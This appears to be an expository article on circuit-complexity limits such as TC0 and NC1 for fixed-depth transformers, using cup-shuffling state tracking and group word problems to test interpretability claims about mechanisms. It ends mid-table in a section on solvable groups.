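# Circuit-complexity bounds such as TC0 as tests of how trained transformers compute

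## Background: transformers, circuits and claims about mechanisms

Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, classifies problems by the size and depth of the logic circuits that solve them. Since about 2020, researchers have applied it to transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all large language models, and have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only a limited class of problems. These proofs also matter to researchers who study the internals of trained networks to find out which algorithms they run. If an architecture cannot run an algorithm, no trained network with that architecture runs it. This argument is sound, but what it rules out depends heavily on the conditions under which the proofs hold.

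The usual test case is a shuffling game. Five cups, A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in 3 and 5, then those in 4 and 2, and asks where each cup is now. The row goes from ABCDE to CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA, so cup A ends up in position 5. The order of the swaps matters, because if the first two were done in reverse order, cup A would end up in position 3.

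Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, call this kind of problem state tracking. A text gives a sequence of updates to the state of a world, and the task is to work out the final state. They find the same structure in chess moves, in Python code that reassigns variables and in stories where people trade coins. Long logs and edit histories also have this structure. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model usually reads any single event correctly, and that the difficulty is composing the events. On documents with 1,000 room swaps, three of the ten models tested solved all five documents by reasoning alone, while five solved at most one.

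One way to track a thousand swaps among a row of cups is sequential simulation, which applies the swaps one at a time and updates the order of the cups after each. Another is an associative scan, which first merges consecutive swaps into single reshuffles. For example, swapping positions 1 and 3 and then 3 and 5 amounts to one reshuffle that sends the cup in position 1 to 5, the one in 5 to 3 and the one in 3 to 1. Merging in pairs turns 1,000 swaps into 500 reshuffles, then 250, and after ten rounds a single reshuffle is left. The scan does about as much work as sequential simulation, but most of that work can happen at the same time.

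### One pass through a transformer

A transformer first turns each input token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and each layer has two parts.

The first part of each layer is attention. For each position i, the layer computes a score against every position j, converts the scores into positive weights α_ij that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average Σ_j α_ij v_j, where v_j is a transformed copy of the vector at position j. In a language model, position i draws only on itself and earlier positions. The second part is a small feed-forward network that applies the same weights to each position separately. The layer adds the results to the existing vectors and passes them on. After the last layer, a simple readout of one vector, typically the final one, gives the answer. Kolaitis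 and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, write the forward pass as a composition of L such layers, where L does not depend on the length of the input.

For example, a single transformer layer can decide whether most of the bits in a string are 1, however long the string, provided its numbers are precise enough. If attention gives each of the n positions the weight 1/n, the average is the fraction of 1s in the string, and the feed-forward network only has to compare that fraction with one half.

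Each layer's vectors depend only on vectors from the layer before, so the hardware can compute all positions in a layer at once. This is much of the reason transformers became dominant. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* (2024) explains that this design let engineers spread the training of very large networks over many processors. But serial steps, where one result depends on another, come only from the stack of layers. A network with 32 layers has 32 rounds of attention whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand.

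A transformer could track the cups by applying one swap per layer, but its depth would then have to grow with the length of the list, as Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Olmo Hybrid*. Merging the swaps in pairs takes far fewer rounds, though the number still grows with the list. A model that writes intermediate tokens and reads them back gets another pass through its layers for each one, so it can do more steps in sequence. The limits below concern the fixed-depth transformer, which has a set number of layers and runs once, with no intermediate tokens.

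### Mechanism hypotheses, probes and patching

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs are good, but nobody writes the algorithm that the trained network runs, so researchers have to investigate what its layers do. This field is called mechanistic interpretability, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists its targets as features, circuits and learned algorithms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse-engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. A mechanism hypothesis is a claim about which algorithm the layers carry out on a task. The way people do a task is a poor guide to the algorithm a network uses. For example, one small transformer trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic)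 used a method built on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

A hypothesis about a mechanism is testable only if it predicts something about the network's internals. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) made such predictions for the shuffling game by working out what results two standard tools should give under each candidate algorithm.

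One tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read some quantity from the activation vectors of a frozen network. For the cups, the quantity is the row after each swap. Under sequential simulation, the state after swap t first appears at layer t, so with T swaps a probe at layer l should predict about l of the T states correctly. An associative scan doubles the length of the merged stretch at every layer, so the probe should predict about 2^l states correctly. With 64 swaps, a probe at layer 5 should therefore get roughly 5 states right under sequential simulation and 32 under an associative scan. A third possibility is a shortcut, a shallow parallel computation that produces the answer of a sequential process without following its steps. If the shortcut needs only a constant number of layers, the probe should predict every state correctly from some fixed layer onward.

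A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. Activation patching addresses this by replacing an internal activation with one from another input and checking whether the output changes. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher runs a model on "the capital of France is", pastes in activations from "the capital of Italy is", and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.

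With the cups, Li and colleagues take a clean list and a corrupted copy that differs only in its first reshuffle. They run the network on the corrupted copy, paste in the clean activations for all positions up to t at one layer, and measure how far the clean answer comes back. Write LD for the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted one. The score is

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted),

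so 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 that it restored the clean answer in full. Under sequential simulation, the effect of the first reshuffle has already moved past position t in any layer deeper than t, and patching there should do nothing. Under an associative scan the effect travels much faster, and the stretch that a researcher must patch grows exponentially with depth.

Probes detect only correlations, and patching shows only what differs between two inputs. The capitals experiment, for example, doesn't show how the model represents that the answer is a city. Sharkey and colleagues regret that researchers in their field have often presented hypotheses as conclusions, and they list cases where different methods produced different explanations of the same behaviour. A constraint derived from the architecture, without interpreting activations, would be a useful independent check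 on such explanations.

### Circuits and three classes of problems

The word "circuit" has two meanings here, which causes some confusion. Interpretability researchers use it for a group of components in a network that together produce a behaviour. In complexity theory, a circuit is a diagram of logic gates without loops. Each gate computes a simple function of input bits or other gates' outputs, and a last gate produces the circuit's output. The size of the circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is also the time the circuit needs if every gate works as soon as its inputs are ready.

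A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Theorists study how size and depth grow with n. In all three classes below, size grows at most polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n.

| Class | Gates | Depth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR, NOT, with any number of inputs | constant | AND of n bits |
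| TC0 | the same, plus threshold gates | constant | majority of n bits |
| NC1 | AND, OR, NOT, with at most two inputs | proportional to log n | value of a nested formula |

A single AND gate can check whether n bits are all 1, for any n. The majority function checks whether more than half of them are 1. A single threshold gate, which outputs 1 when at least k of its inputs are 1, can compute majority with k set just above n/2. AND, OR and NOT gates alone cannot compute it in constant depth and polynomial size, a result Kolaitis and Sengupta credit to a 1984 paper by Furst, Saxe and Sipser. TC0 is therefore strictly larger than AC0. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) also places sorting, integer multiplication and integer division in TC0.

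NC1 includes the problem of evaluating formulas such as ((1 AND 0) OR (1 AND 1)) AND ((0 OR 1) AND (1 OR 0)). Two-input gates reduce its eight bits to four, then two, then one, in three levels. Doubling the number of bits adds only one level, so the depth is logarithmic in the number of bits. Lopsided formulas require a cleverer method, but evaluating them is also in NC1. Two-input gates arranged in logarithmic depth can also compute a large AND, OR or threshold gate, so NC1 contains all of TC0.

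Most theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it. A proof seems far off. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) notes that strong lower bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three. Recent AI-produced mathematics has not settled the question either. The *OpenAI Math Collection* listed 40 families of results in theoretical computer science in October 2026, including the Unique Games Conjecture but not a separation of TC0 from NC1.

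### Bounds, reductions and completeness

An upper bound on a type of network is a proof that everything such networks can compute lies inside some class. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved one for fixed-depth transformers with log precision, meaning that each number in the network is stored in a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. They showed that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate these networks, so everything the networks compute is in TC0.

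A reduction from problem X to problem Y uses little computation to turn each instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer, so any method for solving Y can also be used to solve X. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it.

The shuffling game is complete for NC1. In the 1980s, David Barrington showed how to translate any problem in NC1, including formula evaluation, into a list of reshuffles of five objects. If constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size could track the objects through lists of every length, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. Assuming the classes differ, neither these circuits nor fixed-depth transformers with log precision can do the task.

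### From a bound to a trained network

Suppose someone trains a twelve-layer transformer on lists of up to 100 swaps and it gets nearly all of them right. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about exact answers at every length. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that such networks may easily solve hard problems when n is small. In principle, a lookup table could handle any bounded length. But with ten possible swaps of five cups, there are 10^100 different lists of 100 swaps, so a network that succeeds on new lists must be doing more than looking up memorized answers.

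Strobl and colleagues give two reasons why limits on unbounded inputs matter even though every real model has a maximum input length. This maximum keeps growing, and some theoretical limits seem to show up even on short inputs. In one experiment, transformers failed to learn parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) on strings of 2 to 50 bits. The TC0 bound cannot explain this failure, because parity is inside TC0, so the experiment lends little support to that bound in particular.

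Merrill and Sabharwal also propose the reverse inference, that if a trained transformer generalised perfectly to harder instances than those in its training data, this would hint that the problem belongs to TC0 after all. So if a network seems to solve the cup problem, either the conjecture is false or the network computes something that gives the right answers on the lists people have tried but gives wrong answers on some longer ones. Someone who accepts the conjecture has to accept the second explanation.

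That choice makes some mechanism hypotheses doubtful. The hypothesis that a network applies each swap in turn, taken literally, describes a procedure that is correct for lists of any length. If the conjecture holds, a fixed-depth transformer cannot implement such a procedure, though it might well implement one that applies the first twelve swaps in turn. The tests a researcher runs may not distinguish the two. If no network of a certain kind can compute a function at every length, the question is which accounts of a network that seems to compute it are ruled out and which remain possible.

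## From a transformer to a threshold circuit

How much the TC0 bound rules out depends on what its proof assumes. For any fixed-depth transformer with log precision and any input length n, Merrill and Sabharwal build a threshold circuit that gives the same output as the transformer on every input of that length. The number of gates in the circuit grows polynomially with n, while its depth stays constant.

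### One layer as a circuit

Suppose each position holds a vector of c log₂ n bits in total, where c is a constant. For n = 1,024 and c = 1, that is ten bits, just enough to write down the number of any position. One position can therefore point to another, but ten bits are far too few to hold the whole input.

The proof lets the scoring function and the feed-forward part be arbitrary functions of the vectors they act on, so it depends on this shortage of space. If a vector had room for the entire list of cup swaps, attention could pack the list into one vector, and some feed-forward function would map that vector directly to the answer. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that earlier proofs that transformers are Turing-complete (able to run any algorithm) assumed infinite precision and arbitrarily powerful feed-forward networks.

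A shallow circuit can compute any function of a few bits by storing its table of values. For a function of three bits, the circuit has one AND gate for each of the eight possible inputs, and that gate outputs 1 only on its own input. The gate for 101, for example, takes x1, NOT x2 and x3. Each output bit has one OR gate, connected to the AND gates for the inputs where that bit should be 1. The circuit has three levels of gates whatever the function is. With c log n input bits, the table has 2^(c log n) = n^c rows, so a circuit with m output bits needs at most n^c + c log n + m gates. If the vectors had n bits, the table would have 2^n rows and the circuit would be too large for TC0.

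An attention head at position i computes

a_i = Σ_j s(h_i, h_j) · h_j / Z_i, where Z_i = Σ_j s(h_i, h_j).

Here h_j is the vector at position j, s is the score after the network has made it positive, and dividing by Z_i makes the weights add up to 1. In the usual choice, called softmax, s is the exponential of the raw score. The circuit does the work of the layer in five stages:

1. It looks up s(h_i, h_j) for all n² pairs of positions at once, with a separate copy of the table for each pair (depth 3).
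2. It adds up the n scores for each i to get Z_i. Write d⊕ for the depth of a circuit that adds n numbers.
3. It looks up s(h_i, h_j) · h_j / Z_i for every pair (depth 3).
4. It adds up these weighted vectors for each i (depth d⊕ again).
5. It looks up the new vector at each position from the head outputs and the old vector (depth 3). This table covers the feed-forward network, the normalisation and the addition to the existing vector.

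Another table can handle the division in stage 3, because the three quantities involved have only 3c log n bits in total. Division could be difficult with longer inputs, since even multiplying two n-bit numbers is beyond AC0.

A lookup table can't compute the sums, because n scores together have too many bits. The sums are the only stages that require threshold gates. In the proof, half of a number's p bits encode an integer m and the other half an exponent e, and the number is m · 2^e. The circuit first multiplies all the numbers by the same power of two to make them integers. These integers can have up to p/2 + 2 · 2^(p/2) bits, which is polynomial in n when p = c log n. The circuit then adds the n integers column by column, as if they were written one above the other. In each column, one threshold gate tests for at least one 1, another for at least two, and so on up to n, and together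 the gates give the exact number of 1s. A classical construction then combines the columns and their carries in a fixed number of further levels. Finally, the circuit keeps only the leading p/2 bits, as a computer would.

One layer therefore has depth 9 + 2d⊕. Looking up the initial vectors takes 3 more levels, so a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d. For twelve layers that is 111 + 24d⊕, regardless of input length. If the number of layers grew with log n, the size would still be polynomial, but the depth would also grow, and the argument would no longer show that the network is in TC0. Intermediate tokens break the argument in a similar way, because each one feeds an output back in as input to the whole stack of layers.

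The proof does not depend on softmax, and s can be any function of two vectors. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, apply a bound of this kind to a task whose input lists the links of two chains in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point. The model has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. They prove that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, then for any fixed depth there is some chain length at which no log-precision weights reliably produce the answer in one pass. They do not specify this length. Their argument also covers normalisation layers and feed-forward layers whose width is polynomial in the input length.

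### A size count for 1,024 tokens

The counts below come from applying the formula for table size to a transformer with n = 1,024, one attention head, 10-bit vectors and 10-bit scores. They only illustrate the sizes involved, since no real network is this small and nobody would build the circuit.

| Table | Input bits | Gates per copy | Copies | Gates in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 20 | 1,048,606 | 1,048,576 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
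| Weighted vectors | 30 | 1,073,741,864 | 1,048,576 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| New vectors | 20 | 1,048,606 | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10^9 |

The sums need comparatively few gates. A 10-bit number with a 5-bit exponent becomes an integer of at most 69 bits, so counting the 1s in every column takes about 71,000 threshold gates for each of the 2,048 sums, excluding carries.

So one layer needs about 10^15 gates, nearly all of them for the weighted vectors. Doubling the input to 2,048 tokens, with 11-bit vectors, multiplies the gate count by 32, because the dominant term is n^5.

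A polynomial-size table can be enormous for realistic vectors. A model with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits at each position stores 65,536 bits there. For n = 1,024, this means c is about 6,554, and the score table, which reads two such vectors, has around n^13,107 rows. Doing the arithmetic directly would take far fewer gates than storing tables. Either way, the theorem describes what happens as n grows while c stays the same, so it gives no useful estimate of the resources that a particular model has at a particular length.

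### One construction for all lengths

The definition so far allows the circuits for different input lengths to be unrelated, so a circuit family can solve problems that no algorithm can. Suppose all computer programs are numbered, and the task is to decide, given a string of n ones, whether program n ever halts. For each n the answer is either yes or no, so a circuit that always outputs the right constant handles that length. Together, these circuits solve the halting problem in AC0, even though no algorithm could construct them all.

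Complexity theorists exclude such families by requiring uniformity, which means that a single program must be able to construct the circuit for any given n. Under L-uniformity, the program may use only memory proportional to log n, which is enough for a fixed number of counters. Merrill and Sabharwal show that such a program can print their circuit. It loops over layers, positions and pairs, and pads all tables of the same kind to equal size so that it can calculate where each output sits. To fill in a table, it computes the function's value on every possible input. The scoring and feed-forward functions must therefore be computable in memory proportional to log n, which the simpler non-uniform proof doesn't need to assume. Ordinary feed-forward networks on numbers of this size meet this requirement.

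A stricter version, DLOGTIME uniformity, requires a program that answers any question about a single gate or wire in time proportional to log n. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) lists the earlier bounds by this criterion. These bounds moved from non-uniform TC0 in 2022 to DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 in 2023.

Uniform bounds suit the question about mechanisms because a trained network applies the same weights at every length, and a mechanism hypothesis such as "the layers merge neighbouring swaps" describes one procedure for all lengths. A bound that still allowed the halting problem would be an odd constraint on either. Uniform classes also allow comparisons with ordinary algorithms. For example, checking whether a set of if-then rules is consistent (Horn satisfiability) is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. If uniform TC0 is smaller than the class of polynomial-time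 problems, then no fixed-depth transformer with log precision solves Horn satisfiability exactly at all lengths.

### Other kinds of attention and precision

Since only the sums require threshold gates, changing how a head sums can change the class.

In unique hard attention, each head copies the vector from the single highest-scoring position, so it doesn't need to add anything up. Finding the largest of n numbers takes only AND, OR and NOT gates. Hahn (2020) and Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) showed that transformers of this kind stay inside AC0, so they can't compute the majority of n bits. According to *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025), Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2024) showed that these transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages when each position sees only earlier ones and the numbers have fixed precision. A language is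 a set of strings, and it is star-free if a regular expression can describe it using complements but not the repetition operator. For example, the set of strings with no two b's in a row is star-free, but the set of strings with an even number of b's is not.

Averaging attention gives equal weight to all positions that tie for the highest score. A head can then average over the whole input, which lets the network compute majority, a function outside AC0. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2022) placed such transformers in TC0, assuming log precision. Chiang removes the limit on precision, at least for networks with rational weights and no normalisation layers, by storing every number as an exact fraction. Adding n fractions over a common denominator multiplies the number of bits by at most about n, so after L layers the numbers have on the order of n^L bits, apart from a factor for the position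 encoding. For fixed L, this is polynomial in n, and threshold circuits can still handle the arithmetic. The proof uses fixed depth to limit both the length of the numbers and the number of levels in the circuit.

Chiang also extends the bound for softmax from a logarithmic to a polynomial number of bits. Tables would be too large at that precision, so the circuit must do the arithmetic itself. Hesse, Allender and Barrington (2002) showed that TC0 contains division and the multiplication of n numbers. The circuit uses this result, and it computes exponentials from the first terms of their power series. A vector can now hold the entire input, which the proof by Merrill and Sabharwal could not have allowed. However, the feed-forward part can no longer be an arbitrary function and must consist of the operations that transformers actually perform.

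Even a transformer that computes softmax attention with exact real numbers is subject to the TC0 bound if its outputs aren't too close to the decision threshold. Suppose the network answers yes when its output is positive, and the output always differs from zero by at least 2^(−q(n)) for some polynomial q. A TC0 circuit can approximate the output to within that margin, so it gives the same answers. Chiang concedes that these levels of precision go far beyond what is practical. They are still useful for an impossibility result, because they rule out the objection that a few more bits of precision might let a transformer escape the bound.

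Lower precision leads to smaller classes, but these depend on how the network rounds. Chiang's softmax proof assumes that the network sums n numbers exactly and then rounds once. Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma (2024) argue for rounding after every addition, a convention that *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) also adopts. Under this convention, repeatedly adding 1 to a total that starts at 0 gets stuck at 256 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant bits, because the format can't represent 257 and rounds it back to 256. Rounding only once at the end would preserve the sign of a sum of plus and minus ones, which is enough to compute majority.

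Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma showed that transformers are in AC0 if they round at every step and use a fixed number of bits per number. They let the width of the vectors grow with log n. Li and Cotterell fix both the precision and the width, use softmax attention over strictly earlier positions, and leave out position encodings. Under fixed precision, only a limited number of attention weights can be non-zero, since a weight of 1/n eventually rounds to zero. They prove that these networks recognise exactly what can be expressed in a small temporal logic whose only temporal operator means "at some earlier position". The logic can express that a string contains an a, or that it contains an a, a b and a c in that order with anything in between. It cannot express that the string ends in a, as *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) notes.

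| Attention | Bits per number | What the networks can compute | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position per head | any | inside AC0 | Hahn; Hao, Angluin and Frank |
| One earlier position per head | fixed | exactly the star-free languages | Yang, Chiang and Angluin |
| Average over ties | proportional to log n | inside TC0 | Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith |
| Average over ties | unlimited | inside TC0 | Chiang |
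| Softmax | proportional to log n | inside TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Softmax | polynomial in n | inside TC0 | Chiang |
| Softmax, width growing with log n | fixed | inside AC0 | Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma |
| Softmax over earlier positions, fixed width, no position encoding | fixed | exactly the temporal logic with "earlier" | Li and Cotterell |

The last two rows are consistent once we count the bits per position. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) defines a transformer's volume as its width times its precision. A vector needs a volume of at least about log n to distinguish n positions. A transformer with fixed width and fixed precision has too little volume for long inputs, which explains why its class is so small. But a large volume isn't enough to take a transformer beyond AC0 if its precision is fixed. Even with polynomial width, it still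 can't count without limit.

### Filler tokens and the exact power of one pass

An upper bound can be loose, and in 2022 Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether transformers can solve every problem in TC0. They proved the weaker result that a transformer with 2d layers can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d if the input contains a description of the circuit. For each gate, attention averages the values of the gate's inputs, which gives the fraction that are 1, and the network compares this fraction with the gate's threshold. The architecture can therefore carry out any TC0 computation if the input describes the circuit for it.

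Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved the full converse three years later in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*. They append blank filler tokens to the input and still run the network only once. The blanks carry no information, but each gets its own vector in every layer, so they provide working space.

Their proof uses a 1990 result by Barrington, Immerman and Straubing that the problems in uniform TC0 are those definable by formulas about positions in the input, using "there is", "for all" and "for most pairs". For example, "some token occurs twice" can be written as "there is an i and there is a j such that i < j and the tokens at i and j are the same". This formula has two variables, so the network gets n² blanks, one for each pair (i, j). Each blank computes i and j from its position by division with remainder, then looks up the two tokens and checks whether they match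 and i is smaller than j.

To evaluate "there is a j", the blank for (i, j) averages the results over all blanks with the same i. If the average is above 1/(2n), at least one of the results was true. For "most pairs", the average runs over both variables and the threshold is one half. Each level of nesting in the formula takes a fixed number of layers, so a fixed formula needs a fixed depth. But each added variable multiplies the number of blanks by n. For n = 1,024, two variables need about a million blanks and three need about a billion.

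The upper bound still holds for the padded network, because padding lengthens the input only polynomially. Padded transformers with log precision therefore compute exactly uniform TC0. The construction uses averaging attention, which softmax can imitate at any given length if its weights are sharp enough, but no single setting works for every length. Svete and colleagues get a matching result for softmax by letting the sharpness depend on the input length n. They also find that padded transformers with fixed precision and enough volume compute exactly AC0.

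Without padding, transformers probably can't do everything in TC0. An attention layer compares n² pairs of positions, while a TC0 circuit may have n^10 gates or more. Svete and colleagues conjecture that unpadded transformers with volume proportional to log n can't compute everything in the class, unless complexity theorists are wrong about how circuit size matters. So showing that a task is outside TC0 rules out an exact solution by an ordinary fixed-depth network, but showing that it is inside doesn't guarantee that the network can do it.

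### Sixteen bits and a finite context

A real network has a fixed number of layers, 16-bit numbers and a maximum context length. A lookup table could cover every input up to that length, so none of these circuit classes strictly rules out any function on those inputs. An idealised model therefore has to let the input grow, and researchers disagree about what else should grow with it.

Li and Cotterell hold the whole transformer fixed, including its precision, as the input gets longer. They argue that actual models run at 16 or 32 bits, so theories that let precision grow overestimate what these models can compute. As evidence, they trained transformers of the kind they analyse on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. For each of five languages in the class they predict these transformers can recognise, at least one run got every test string right. No run did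 so for languages outside the class, where the best accuracy was 52.1% on a parity task and 64.8% on a task that depends on the last symbol. An LSTM (an older recurrent network) solved every task.

The proof doesn't fully explain this striking agreement. The experiments used 32-bit numbers and strings short enough for attention to cover in full, so no attention weights rounded to zero. Something else must have limited the networks at these lengths, perhaps the training or, in the last-symbol task, the lack of position encodings. With position information, a head could attend to the previous token.

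Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that real precision is fixed, which is more restrictive than log precision. They defend their assumption as a way to capture the fact that 16 or 32 bits are few compared with the length of the input, which was 2,048 tokens in GPT-3. The assumption roughly fits these figures. Identifying one position among 2,048 takes 11 bits, and one among a million takes 20, so a number or two per position is enough for a network to tell its positions apart. It would lose this ability only at much greater lengths.

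Another option is to keep the precision low and let the network grow. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, let depth and width increase with the logarithm of the maximum context length, on the grounds that practical models are large and deep but use few bits. They calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for their constructions up to contexts of about 10^38 tokens, whereas earlier constructions based on log precision can fail at short contexts even with 32 bits. In an experiment with small transformers that solve Sudokus by writing out a search, larger models handled long contexts better, while going from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference, which suggests that precision wasn't the limiting factor, at least on that task.

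If a transformer's depth can grow with the logarithm of the maximum input length, it can recognise any regular language up to that length in a single pass, which covers the shuffling game. This does not contradict the TC0 bound, which applies to transformers whose depth stays fixed as the list of swaps gets longer.

Floating-point arithmetic complicates all of these models. Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, show that a transformer can pick up information about the order of its inputs even without position encodings, because the order of additions affects rounding. This would be impossible with exact arithmetic and attention over the whole input. They also find that what such a transformer can represent depends on input length, because long sums eventually stop changing as more terms are added. Svete and colleagues, who work with fixed-point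 numbers, warn that their upper bounds may not hold for floating point.

The generous idealisation, which allows log n bits per number, is safer for rejecting a mechanism. If a task is impossible with log n bits, it is also impossible with a fixed number of bits, and AC0 lies inside TC0. The stricter classes exclude more, but some of what they exclude happens in practice. For example, majority is outside AC0, so on the fixed-precision view no transformer computes it at every length. Yet the standard 16-bit format has steps of 1/2,048 just above one half, fine enough for an average over several hundred positions to separate a bare majority from a tie. Someone who used AC0 to reject the hypothesis that a head counts the 1s could easily be wrong about a network that has only seen inputs of that length.

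## Composing permutations: which state-tracking tasks lie beyond the bound

The TC0 bound rules out only tasks that lie outside TC0, and whether the shuffling game is one of them depends on the number of cups. With three or four cups, a threshold circuit of constant depth can work out the final row, however long the list of moves. With five cups, this is impossible unless TC0 and NC1 are the same class. The order of the moves matters in all of these games, so order alone doesn't put a task outside TC0. The difference comes from an algebraic property of the moves, which also determines whether many other state-tracking tasks lie in TC0.

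### Groups and their word problems

A group is a set of moves in which any two moves combine into a move in the set, one move (the identity, e) changes nothing, and every move a has an inverse a⁻¹ that undoes it. Combining must also be associative, which means that if ab is a followed by b, then (ab)c and a(bc) are the same move. The reshuffles of three cups form the group S3, which has 6 elements. Four cups give S4, with 24 elements, and five give S5, with 120. The even reshuffles, which take an even number of swaps, form the groups A3, A4 and A5, each half the size of the corresponding S group.

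The word problem for a group is to decide whether the product of a sequence of its elements is the identity, as Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) define it in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*. Training experiments usually require the product itself, as does Barrington's (1986) version in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*. The two versions are about equally hard for circuits. To find the product of a list in S5, a circuit can run 120 copies of the yes-or-no version in parallel, each with the inverse of a different element of S5 added to the end of the list. Exactly one copy gives the identity, and the element whose inverse was added in that copy is the product.

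Merrill and colleagues give the example of a world with a single light switch. The group has two elements, "flip" and "do nothing", and the product of a list depends only on whether the number of flips is odd. Every commutative group is easy because the order of the elements makes no difference. A circuit only has to count how often each element occurs, and threshold gates can do this in constant depth.

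### Three cups: a parity and a signed sum

S3 is not commutative, but counting is still enough. Its elements are the ways to reshuffle three cups in a row, ABC. A turn, r, moves the last cup to the front and the others one place to the right, so ABC becomes CAB. A flip, x, reverses the row, so ABC becomes CBA. Three turns restore the original order, and so do two flips. Every reshuffle consists of c turns followed by b flips, where c is 0, 1 or 2 and b is 0 or 1, so each element of the list has the form r^c x^b.

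A flip followed by a turn has the same effect as a backward turn followed by a flip. From ABC, a flip and a turn give CBA and then ACB, while a backward turn and a flip give BCA and then ACB. In symbols, x r = r⁻¹ x. This rule makes it possible to move every flip to the end of the list, as long as each turn that a flip passes changes direction. A turn that an even number of flips pass keeps its original direction. The product of n elements is therefore r^C x^B, where

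B = b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ (mod 2),

C = Σᵢ (−1)^(b₁ + … + bᵢ₋₁) cᵢ (mod 3).

B is a parity, and C is a sum in which the sign of each term depends on the parity of the flips before it. For example, take the list rx, r, r²x, rx:

| Element | Turns | Flip | Flips before it | Term in C | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rx | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | BAC |
| r | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | CBA |
| r²x | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | CAB |
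| rx | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 | ACB |

The terms add up to −1, which is 2 modulo 3, and the three flips have parity 1, so the product is r²x. Two turns take ABC to BCA, and the flip then gives ACB, which matches the last row of the table.

The formula doesn't use the last column. A threshold circuit can compute the parity of the flips before every position in parallel, then the signs, then the sum modulo 3. For the sum modulo 3, it counts the 1s exactly and uses an OR gate to check whether the count is one of those with the right remainder. The circuit's depth stays constant as the list gets longer. The same calculation on the first i elements gives the row after move i, so a network could output every intermediate row without deriving any row from the one before it. Correctly reporting the arrangement after each move of a three-cup game is therefore weak evidence of sequential simulation.

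### Four cups, and why five are different

There are three ways to split four positions into two pairs: 12|34, 13|24 and 14|23. Every reshuffle of four cups also reshuffles these three pairings. For example, swapping positions 1 and 2 leaves 12|34 alone and exchanges the other two. A circuit can therefore begin by solving a three-object problem about the pairings. This leaves a word problem in the four-element group V4, which consists of the identity and the three double swaps, such as swapping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 at once. Double swaps commute, so the circuit can solve this remaining problem by computing two more parities.

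Barrington's general argument repeats a step of this kind. Suppose that N is a subgroup of G, that b n b⁻¹ is in N whenever n is in N and b is in G, and that every element of G has the form n a^k for some n in N and one fixed element a. Write the list as n₁a^k₁, n₂a^k₂ and so on, and let bᵢ be a raised to the power k₁ + … + kᵢ. Then

g₁g₂…gₘ = n₁ · (b₁n₂b₁⁻¹) · (b₂n₃b₂⁻¹) · … · (bₘ₋₁nₘbₘ₋₁⁻¹) · bₘ.

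A circuit can find every bᵢ by counting, since a^k depends only on k modulo some fixed number. The factors before bₘ all belong to N, so multiplying them is a word problem in a smaller group. In S3, N contains the three turns, a is the flip, and the brackets are the turns with their direction corrected. If repeating this step gives smaller and smaller groups until only the identity is left, the number of rounds depends only on the group, not on the length of the list.

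Groups that can be broken down into commutative parts in this way are called solvable. The standard test uses commutators. The commutator of two elements a and b is aba⁻¹b⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when ab = ba. The commutators and their products form the commutator subgroup. Taking commutator subgroups repeatedly gives the derived series, and the group is solvable if this series reaches a subgroup containing only the identity. In S3, every commutator is even, because an element and its inverse are either both even or both odd. The even reshuffles of three cups are the turns, which commute, so the next subgroup in the series contains only the identity.

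| Group | Elements | Derived series | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
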